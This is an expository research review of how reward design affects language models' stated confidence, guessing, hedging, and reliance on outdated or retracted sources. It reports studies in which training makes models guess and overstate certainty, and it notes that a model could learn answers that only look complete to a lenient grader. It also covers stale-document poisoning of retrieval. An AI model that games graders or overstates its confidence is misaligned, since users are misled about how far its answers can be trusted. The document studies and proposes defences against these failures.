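False certainty can take several forms, and a test for one may miss another. Suppose a user asks who runs Norland's central bank, and the model only weakly associates the name Vega with the job. Training might change its answer from "I don't know" to "Vega", a guess that would show up as a lower abstention rate. If the model already answered "Vega" before training, its stated confidence might rise from 60% to 95%, and detecting that requires comparing stated confidence with accuracy. Training might also remove the hedge from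 "I think it's Vega, but I'm not certain", leaving "It's Vega". If the model gives no confidence figure, evaluators have to count the hedges in its prose.

Calibration error alone can hide a rise in confidence. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics with a correctness-only reward. Its average stated confidence rose from 95% to 99%, but its expected calibration error fell from 0.70 to 0.32 because its accuracy rose from 25% to 67%.

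### The same models under different rewards

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the reward. Tan and colleagues ran such experiments on three small models. For their most useful test, they altered HotpotQA much as Damani and colleagues had, keeping both relevant documents for a third of the questions, removing one for another third and removing both for the rest. With both documents removed, the model had to rely on memory or guess.

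The table compares the correctness-only reward with RLCR's formula and the stricter reward mentioned earlier, which gives a right answer its stated confidence c and a wrong answer c + ln(1 − c). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 under the stricter reward, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under RLCR's formula, either error lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

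| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Before reward training | 27.9% | 81% | 0.53 | Not measured |
| | Correctness-only | 42.0% | 97% | 0.55 | Not measured |
| | RLCR | 41.7% | 48% | 0.06 | Not measured |
| | Stricter | 40.1% | 45% | 0.05 | Not measured |
| Qwen 3 4B | Before reward training | 31.5% | 75% | 0.43 | 13.3% |
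| | Correctness-only | 43.7% | 81% | 0.38 | 2.8% |
| | RLCR | 41.7% | 57% | 0.15 | 12.5% |
| | Stricter | 41.0% | 59% | 0.18 | 13.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Before reward training | 30.1% | 76% | 0.46 | 22.2% |
| | Correctness-only | 39.8% | 98% | 0.59 | 0.25% |
| | RLCR | 41.9% | 36% | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| | Stricter | 40.7% | 43% | 0.06 | 14.0% |

The correctness-only reward raised the stated confidence of all three models, and the two models with abstention figures guessed more. Gemma 4 changed most on the questions with both relevant documents removed. On those questions, its abstention rate fell from 42% to 0.3% and its average confidence rose from 60% to 98%, but its accuracy rose only from 9% to 17%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 49% of all responses to 83%.

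The increase in guessing follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument, but the rise in confidence is less obvious, because this reward doesn't depend on confidence. It probably happens because the update applies to everything the model writes, including the confidence figure. Suppose two of four attempts are right and state 95%, while the other two are wrong and state 70%. The right ones score 0.5 above the group average, so training makes their whole text more likely, including the "95%". A wrong answer gets the same score whether it states 95% or 10%.

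RLCR's formula and the stricter reward kept confidence much closer to accuracy. On this task they lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, and Gemma 4 was slightly more accurate with them. The drop in accuracy can be larger. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 42% accuracy with the correctness-only reward and 41% with RLCR's, but only 26% with the stricter one.

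Calibrated confidence didn't guarantee abstention either. With RLCR's reward, Gemma 4 abstained on only 1.6% of questions but stated an average confidence of 36%, so it was guessing while reporting low confidence. These runs count an abstention as a wrong answer, so "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0, and an unlikely guess with accurately stated confidence earns barely more on average. That difference is probably too small to determine whether the model abstains. Tan and colleagues report a single result for each combination of model, task and reward, so chance may also account for some of the variation in abstention. They leave open whether a model should guess with low confidence or say that it lacks information. The choice matters if an application hides the confidence figure, because the user would then see only the guess.

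### Why reasoning models may invent more

Chen and colleagues designed their factuality reward after finding that two reasoning models invented more facts than comparable models. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) also found that six reasoning models had much higher error rates than six ordinary counterparts on three tests of false beliefs and invented facts.

This is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems. Only two of the six models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. One of the tests, HaluEval, also requires the model to choose between two answers, so it can't show whether a model would have abstained if allowed.

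Li and Ng then read 200 HaluEval cases in which the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 was right and R1 was wrong. They traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. Because they chose only cases that R1 got wrong, the sample can't show how often R1's reasoning helped.

Li and Ng's explanation starts from how rarely a model earns a correctness-only reward on hard questions. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, 99 attempts in 100 earn nothing and the other causes a sudden jump in the training signal. In the simplest form of the update, the signal's standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times its average, where p is the chance of a right answer. At 1%, that is about ten times the average, which makes training unstable. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare right one, and many of the answers it tries will be invented. Li and Ng assume this need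 for variety in their proof, so it is the weaker part of the argument.

They add that a model can get stuck. If it gives the same wrong birthday on every attempt, every attempt earns 0, so there is no higher-scoring answer for the update to reinforce. This would explain why a confident error survives training, but not why a model acquires new ones.

Li and Ng's remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning against evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it is neutral, such as "Wait". The total reward adds the average of these scores to the usual point for a correct answer. The method also adjusts the update sentence by sentence. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 above its group's average, but one sentence contradicts the evidence. The words in that sentence receive −0.5, while those in supported sentences keep +0.5. In a below-average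 answer, the method reverses the sign for supported sentences, so that training doesn't discourage true statements. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in models with seven and eight billion parameters.

This method should reduce false statements, but it only partly addresses false certainty. If the evidence names Vega as governor, "Vega is certainly the governor" and "Vega is probably the governor" can both earn a reward of 1, however shaky the model's memory. The method also can't correct a model whose attempts are all identical. They all earn the same reward, so the training signal is zero and reversing its sign has no effect.

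### How often leading models guess

In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, commercial models differed widely in how often they guessed on questions they couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of such questions (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

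These figures can't isolate the effect of any reward, because the models differ in size, training data and effort setting, and their developers may have different policies on when a model should decline a question. To measure a reward's effect, a developer would have to test two versions of one model that differ only in that reward, as Tan and colleagues did with small models.

The rate also leaves out how often a model is right. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 10 of the other 20, so its rate is 50%. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60. Its rate is only 20%, but it gives more wrong answers. And the rate doesn't measure whether a model presented its guesses as guesses or as facts.

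### Graders that mark down hedges

Hedges can disappear from a model's prose even if nobody means to reward certainty, because the grader may give higher scores to text without them. Losing them affects how much readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people playing a trivia game relied on an AI's answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with "I'm certain it's" or something similar. When it began with a hedge, about 90% chose to look the answer up. They relied on plain answers almost as often as on those that claimed certainty, so a plain statement sounds confident even if the model never claims to be sure.

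Zhou and colleagues investigated why models from 2023 used overconfident wording. Base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained on human preferences did the reverse. In four preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of preferred ones. The difference is small, but a reward model trained on such data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The researchers tested it on openings such as "I think it's", so the scores may exaggerate the penalty for hedging in a full answer. The preference training had no fact-checking verifier, so some of the certainty that critics blame on verifiers may come from an earlier stage.

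A model judge can have the same bias even when it is given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which judges compared answers with a reference. The researchers added hedged or confident wording to the answers without changing their substance. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that two judges accepted as correct.

| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
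|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

If a developer used these judges as verifiers, training would remove hedges. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the smaller judge gives an expected reward of 0.78 for a plain answer and 0.34 for a hedged one. The larger judge gives 0.70 and 0.65. Even the smaller gap would favour the plain answer in a training group, because dropping the hedge raises the average reward whether or not the answer is right.

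People who assessed the same kind of material based their verdicts on correctness and didn't show this bias. Some of the judges' errors are understandable, though. One sample hedge begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take for a refusal.

Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the bias was already smaller in the larger judges, so they are poor evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026. A developer can easily repeat the test by adding hedges to answers known to be right and counting how many verdicts change.

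A simple program can penalise hedges too. In their HotpotQA runs, Tan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.7. Under the usual formula, which balances precision and recall, the answer "I think it is Port Vila" scores 0.5 against the reference "Port Vila" (precision 2/6, recall 1), so it would fail. Tan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving the model separate fields for its answer and its doubts.

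### Blanket hedging and needless abstention

If a developer rewards caution so that hedged wording always scores better, a model can fail in the opposite way and hedge everything. It may even exploit a verifier that accepts partial support by writing vague sentences.

Calibration error doesn't detect this kind of hedging when the confidence matches average accuracy. A model that answers 20 questions, gets 15 right and states 75% confidence every time has a calibration error of 0, but a reader can't tell which five answers to check. RLCR's formula gives it 11.25 points, only about 4% less than the 11.7 for the more informative model, which correctly separated its 90% answers from its 60% ones.

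A better test for blanket hedging is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones scores 1. On the altered HotpotQA, the correctness-only reward lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.53 and Gemma 4's from 0.74 to 0.52. Both models stated near-certainty almost every time, so their confidence was barely informative. With RLCR's reward, Qwen scored 0.75 and Gemma 0.73.

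Penalizing misplaced confidence too heavily also makes models abstain when they have the information to answer. When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of the Brier score, Gemma 4 abstained on 43% of all questions. It abstained on 11% of the questions that still had both relevant documents, compared with 0.2% at the normal weight. In runs that rewarded confidence alone, accuracy fell almost to zero.

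A verifier could discourage blanket hedging in prose by converting phrases into numbers before scoring them. Suppose it counts "probably" as 70%, and the model has a 99% chance of being right about a composer's birthplace. Under RLCR's formula, a plain answer counted as 99% scores 0.98 on average, while "probably" scores 0.90. Hedging everything would then lower the model's score on the questions it is most likely to get right. The developer would still have to decide what each phrase means, and readers may understand "probably" differently.

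It is unclear whether false certainty or needless doubt harms readers more. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had the AI sound certain about five wrong answers early on. Players scored 76% in those rounds and 86% in later rounds, when the AI's wording was accurate again. When the AI instead hedged five right answers early on, players scored 66% in those rounds and 98% later. This suggests that needless doubt lowers scores more at the time, but false certainty damages trust for longer. However, each version had only 25 players, and all the questions were about capital cities.

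### Leaving doubtful claims out of long answers

A long answer may contain 20 reliable claims and five unreliable ones, so declining to answer withholds the reliable ones too. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes Calibration-Aware Generation, which tries to keep the reliable claims. A verifier first labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. The model learns by imitating the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, not from a reward.

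The results below are averages over five tests of long answers. "Coverage" compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for that kind of question, and the score combines precision and coverage.

| Model | Training | Precision | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| | Abstention | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 |
| | Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
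| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5 |
| | Abstention | 26.7% | 25.4% | 24.2 |
| | Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8 |

Selecting claims clearly worked better than refusing whole questions, though the scoring exaggerates the difference. An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a page of made-up claims.

The score also doesn't reflect some of the information lost. With the full method, the three Qwen3 models wrote answers 56–63% shorter, but coverage fell much less because it is capped at 100%. Suppose an answer needs 20 supported claims for full coverage. An answer with 40 supported claims and ten unsupported ones scores 89. Cutting it to 20 supported and two unsupported raises the score to 95, even though half of the supported claims are gone.

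Luo and colleagues got the best results when they counted a step as reliable if at least 40–50% of its claims had support. A step could therefore count as reliable even if about half its claims lacked support. When they raised the threshold to 60%, the model became too cautious and left out useful information.

The method is also likely to handle disputes badly. It takes its labels from *VERISCORE*, which puts claims with conflicting evidence in the same category as false ones. A step about the benefits of fasting for people with diabetes could count as unreliable, and the rewritten answer might omit the subject. GPT-5's instructions let it soften a doubtful claim instead of removing it, but the published scores don't separate softened claims from removed ones. Patients need to hear about the disagreement, and a short, confident answer that omits it can mislead them even if it contains no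 false sentences.

### From settled questions to disputed ones

Training that improves calibration on settled questions might also help on disputed ones, but the experiments on reward functions don't establish this. Tan and colleagues used only questions with definite answers. Damani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues showed that calibration can carry over to new subjects, but they too checked answers against answer keys.

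Even on settled questions, a model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on easy and hard questions. Trained with RLCR's reward, Qwen 2.5 3B had a calibration error of only 0.02 on a broad set of mathematics problems. On the easiest third, it was right 95% of the time but stated 86% confidence. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time but stated 50%. The underconfidence and overconfidence nearly cancelled out. If disputed questions resemble the hardest problems, the model might be overconfident on them too, but this is a guess, because medical disputes differ from hard mathematics problems in other ways.

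The two tasks also require different information. A model needs its success rate on similar sums to estimate its chance of solving a sum, but it needs the findings and quality of the trials to describe the dispute over fasting. An answer of 60% may reflect a sound assessment of the trials, or the model may give about 60% for any unfamiliar question.

A direct test would be to train a model with a calibrated reward on settled questions only, then ask it disputed questions on which researchers have already surveyed specialists. If 60% of specialists think fasting helps and 95% think vaccines are safe, the model should be less confident about fasting than about vaccines. It should also attribute the doubt about fasting to the evidence, not to its own memory. The test should include a copy of the model without the reward training, because the model may have been trained on text about both disputes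 before the reward training began.

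## Whether fresh sources cure outdated knowledge

Even a reward that scores confidence correctly will teach old answers if its reference is old. A refreshed answer key or a live web search helps, but in recent experiments models also followed old pages when a search returned them, and they gave incomplete or partly outdated advice even when given the new guideline.

### How fast answer keys go out of date

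In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the answer keys for time-sensitive questions in five popular question sets with answers that a search program found online in July 2025. The key for one set, SelfAware, still lists China as the most populated country, although India has overtaken it.

The drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose answer key differs from the current answer. The misleading rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the key is outdated. If 30 of 100 such questions have outdated keys, the drift score is 30%. If a model gives the current answer to 12 of those 30, its misleading rate is 12%.

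| Question set | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

These figures are rough. When annotators checked 105 of the search program's answers, 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence it had found. If every error made an answer look changed, the true drift score for Natural Questions would be about 15%. BoolQ's score is odd because its questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would match the key about half the time.

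GPT-4o-mini's 24% misleading rate on Natural Questions is also suspicious. The misleading rate can't exceed the drift score, so for the rate to be this high, the model would have to know the current answer to nearly every changed question. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, which may have made its own answers look more current than they were.

### From an outdated test to outdated training

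Training a model against an outdated answer key changes the model, whereas testing against one only lowers its score. If some attempts in training give the old answer and others the current one, as with the marriage count, the update makes the old answer more likely.

If every attempt at the population question gives "India", they all score 0 under SelfAware's key and the update changes nothing. The damage therefore affects facts that the model knows only weakly, which are often recent. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that models knew newer medical guidelines less well than older ones. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping suddenly at the training cutoff.

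An outdated label may do more harm than a random one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes tests in which the answer key for a mathematics problem is a random whole number between 1 and 1,000. A model will rarely produce that number, so training rarely reinforces it. But a model may well produce an outdated answer such as "China", which appears many times in its training data. If the model can identify which keys are outdated, it gets the most reward by repeating them, as the earlier calculation for calibrated rewards showed.

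A developer could refresh the keys with a search program, but one as accurate as the program above would get about one answer in ten wrong. The new keys would also start going out of date immediately.

### What live search leaves unsolved

A verifier that searches the web during training does not rely on a fixed answer key, but it may still read an old copy of a page. Chen, Canini and colleagues tested commercial AI search services between September and November 2026 in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). They asked about a web page they controlled, changed the page and asked again. OpenAI's service gave updated answers from about 30 minutes after the change, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated.

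The team also asked for the current value of public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

A one-day delay matters for breaking news, such as Maduro's capture, but hardly at all for a medical guideline that changes every few years. The delay still makes claims with dates attached less reliable, because the answer doesn't show how old the copy is, and a model could attach today's date to information from the day before.

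A more lasting problem is that search engines return old pages along with new ones. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search tools and asked them 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Search changed accuracy on the current guideline by between −3.2 and +5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the tool. In one failure, the search returned the right guideline along with other pages, and the model still answered incorrectly, which the team attributes to conflicts between the pages.

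Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how much harm an outdated document does. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine of deference to federal agencies. They asked each model questions about these reversals without any documents, kept the questions it answered correctly, and asked those again with one outdated document.

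On medical questions, the outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, but only 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 18 in software. Current documents were just as persuasive, correcting 97–100% of the medical answers that six open models had got wrong.

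An ordinary search is probably less harmful, because each document in this test was a single line of advice with a year, and the model saw no competing page. But rewarding claims that the retrieved pages support trains the model to do what the instruction asked, so when the pages are old, the model may learn to give up correct answers. The verifier is usually also a language model reading retrieved pages, so it may make the same mistake when it labels a claim.

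### Publication dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models use dates to decide if a document still applies. They used 50 of the reversals, for which official sources made clear when the old advice ended. For each reversal, they showed the model the old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. A model passed if it gave the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

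| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

A publication date shows only when the advice began. A document from 2015 may still apply in 2026, so the model also needs information about whether the advice has been replaced. With an explicit end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers traced the large models' choices to parts of the network that also handle ordinary date comparisons and numerical thresholds, which fits this explanation. Smaller versions of both models improved much less, so a developer who uses a small verifier can't assume it will apply an end date correctly.

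Ranking search results partly by date is a weaker remedy. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that weighted relevance and recency equally, with a small bonus for wording that marks a replacement. With correct dates, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the share fell from 62% to 53%. With incorrect dates, the ranking never selected the current document.

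*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a stricter method that deletes an old value from the system's store when a new one replaces it. A conventional retrieval system that had to answer gave the old value 15–40% of the time. Deletion reduced this to 0–3%. Deletion suits software settings, where one record clearly replaces another. But no developer can delete old guidelines from the web, and a store without old values can't support answers about the past.

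### Whether training helps a model drop an old belief

A reward could in principle teach a model to side with new evidence. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in a game where the right amount of doubt can be calculated. A key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures with the key:

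chance that the lock has changed = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With only one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the chance passes 44%, so a player should switch after two failures.

The team trained small language models on nine million games. The models' probability of choosing the hammer over the key was 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the calculated chances. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for winning, and the probability fell to 10% after one failure and rose to 77% after two. Training made the models more decisive in both directions and didn't make them cling to the key. It also made their choices a worse guide to the real chances, because the reward depended only on winning.

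But when the original games rarely showed a player switching to the hammer in time (in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures), none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Training instead reduced the models' already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Models can learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins.

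The expected number of such groups predicted which runs would succeed. A run had about a one in ten chance of learning the switch with 10 expected groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a nine in ten chance with 80. When the researchers gave the models four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game, but the same kind of count applies to facts. Suppose Norland's central bank has a new governor, and the model writes the new name once in 1,000 attempts. A group of four attempts then has about a 0.4% chance (1 − 0.999⁴) of containing the name at least once, so it would take nearly 8,800 groups to get 35 that do. If the model writes the name once in 20 attempts, about 190 groups are enough. For a fixed number of attempts, many small groups also work better than a few large ones. In the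 game, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of four and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

All this assumes that correct answers receive a reward. If the answer key still lists Vega as governor, the model gets no reward for naming the new governor, however often it does so, and training strengthens its old belief.

The experiment used models with at most 85 million parameters, and their evidence was a failed tool rather than a document. Ahmed and colleagues found that larger models already follow a current document readily. But when an old document is also present, they may choose the current one too rarely for training to reinforce that choice. A developer can measure how often they choose it before training begins.

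### Noticing a revised guideline without fully applying it

A model can find the right document and still give an outdated answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every clinically important part of the revision.

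| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol performed best of the 14 models tested. All of the models recognised changes more often than they fully incorporated them, with gaps of 20 to 37 percentage points, and the gap wasn't reliably smaller in larger versions of the same model.

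An incomplete answer isn't always dangerous. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were still consistent with the new guideline. The sample contained extra cases of some difficult revisions, so these proportions don't apply to the whole test.

Qwen3-4B's answers kept old advice most often when the guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of answers), extended it to more patients (10.6%) or restricted it to fewer (9.2%), compared with 3.0% when the guideline added a new recommendation. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as text length, old advice was also more common with changes to procedures than with additions. One likely reason is that these revisions keep most of the old sentence's wording. If "all patients should" becomes "some patients may", a model can copy nearly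 every word of the new sentence and still get the advice wrong.

Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of complete replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, the lowest rate for any type. The differences in full incorporation across all 12 types weren't statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain.

Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers overall still gave the old advice, but 41.5% failed to incorporate the whole revision. Most failures were therefore other errors, such as a missing condition or the wrong strength. A claim-by-claim verifier is badly suited to catching missing conditions, because every claim in the answer may still be supported.

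Zeng and colleagues also tried instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence. The share of answers that still contained old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the updated evidence barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

### Papers that journals have retracted

Old copies of a retracted paper often stay in circulation without a warning, whereas a new edition of a guideline usually makes clear what it replaces. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models ran offline, and their training data extended at least nine months beyond that date. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek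 R1 88%.

The models often explained that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, so they may not have drawn on their training data at all. They rarely made the opposite mistake. Given titles and abstracts from a large set of ordinary papers, they made 28 false claims of retraction against about 48,800 correct answers. When they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave wrong reasons.

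These results don't apply to models that look papers up online. But a search tool helps only if the model uses it to check for a retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. The paper proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific work:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

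If an answer supports its claims with ten papers and two are retracted, it scores 0.8. A model can still discuss the history of a retraction, including why a famous result was discredited, without lowering its score.

Adding a date can't fix a claim that rests on a retracted paper, just as it couldn't fix the old claim about Gerhard Fischer and the metal detector. But a retraction doesn't prove the finding is false, since other studies may support it. The verifier should discard the retracted paper and judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

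### Removing a claim from the model

Another option is to erase the old claim from the model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested methods of "unlearning", which train a model to stop giving certain answers. They wrote several questions about each scientific claim, trained the model to forget the answers to some of them, and tested it on all of them. If the claim had been erased, accuracy should also have fallen on the questions left out of the training.

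One part of the test used two sets of differently worded questions about 141 claims from papers that journals had since retracted. Training OLMo 3 7B on the first set with a method called gradient difference lowered its accuracy on that set from 87.9% to 44.6%, but its accuracy on the second set fell only from 84.6% to 78.5%. The model had mostly stopped answering particular questions and could still produce the claims when the wording changed. The pattern wasn't completely consistent, because training on the second set lowered accuracy on the first from 87.9% to 54.9%.

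A different method removed much more from Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 33.1% on the questions used for training and from 76.2% to 12.8% on the others. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 51.1%.

Even perfect removal of outdated claims would discard useful knowledge. A model with no knowledge of an old guideline couldn't explain why a doctor prescribed a drug in 2019, or warn a patient that the advice on an old leaflet no longer applies. For most revised claims, the better goal is for the model to stop presenting the old claim as current.

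### A check for one guideline change

To pursue this goal, a verifier would need a record of the revision as well as the newest source. Ahmed and colleagues mention that doctors now prescribe beta-blockers, a heart drug, less routinely after some heart attacks. The following record is an invented example of such a change, set in Norland.

| | Old recommendation | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|
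| Advice | All patients should take beta-blockers after a heart attack | Patients whose hearts pump weakly should take them, and other patients don't routinely need them |
| Valid from | 1 June 2017 | 1 March 2026 |
| Valid until | 28 February 2026 | No end date yet |
| Type of change | | Restricted to fewer patients |

The verifier first selects the recommendation in force on the date to which the answer applies. For a question about today, that recommendation covers who should take the drug and who doesn't routinely need it, and an answer earns half a point for each part. An answer that presents the old advice as current scores −1, whatever else it contains. Mentioning the old advice as history carries no penalty.

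The table compares this check with two ordinary claim-by-claim checks. One uses both guidelines and accepts a claim if either supports it. The other uses only the new guideline, which we assume doesn't describe the old one.

| Answer to a question about today's advice | Both guidelines | New guideline only | Revision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All patients should take beta-blockers after a heart attack." | 1 | 0 | −1 |
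| "The guideline now limits routine beta-blockers to patients with weak hearts. All patients should still go home with a prescription." | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| "Norland has a new guideline on beta-blockers." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Patients with weak hearts should take beta-blockers." | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Since March 2026, only patients with weak hearts have routinely needed beta-blockers. Before that, the advice covered everyone." | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

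With both guidelines as the reference, the outdated answer and the best answer get the same reward. Using only the new guideline catches the outdated answer, but it also penalises the best answer for describing the history accurately and gives full marks to an answer that contains no advice. In a training group of these five answers, the average reward under that check is 0.6, so the update would discourage the best answer and favour the one with no advice. With the revision record, the average is −0.1, and the best answer scores 1.1 points above that average.

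If the user asks what the guideline recommended in 2020, the verifier selects the old recommendation, and the first answer is correct if put in the past tense. A retraction needs a different kind of entry because it withdraws a paper's support for every date. The record should also list copies of the old guideline under one origin so they don't count as independent support.

Zeng and colleagues provide a way to build such records. Their verification program checks whether each guideline contains the advice attributed to it, whether the two recommendations concern the same clinical question, and whether the change is real and clinically important. Of 1,849 candidate changes, 1,709 passed. Language models extracted and verified the changes, so doctors would still need to check the records before a developer used them for training.

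The scoring would also be imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with the surgeons' final verdict on full incorporation 85% of the time and was more lenient than they were, so a model in training might learn to write answers that only look complete. Coverage is also limited, because the team found usable full text of both versions for only 379 of the 1,266 guideline updates it identified, even though medical organisations publish their revisions formally.
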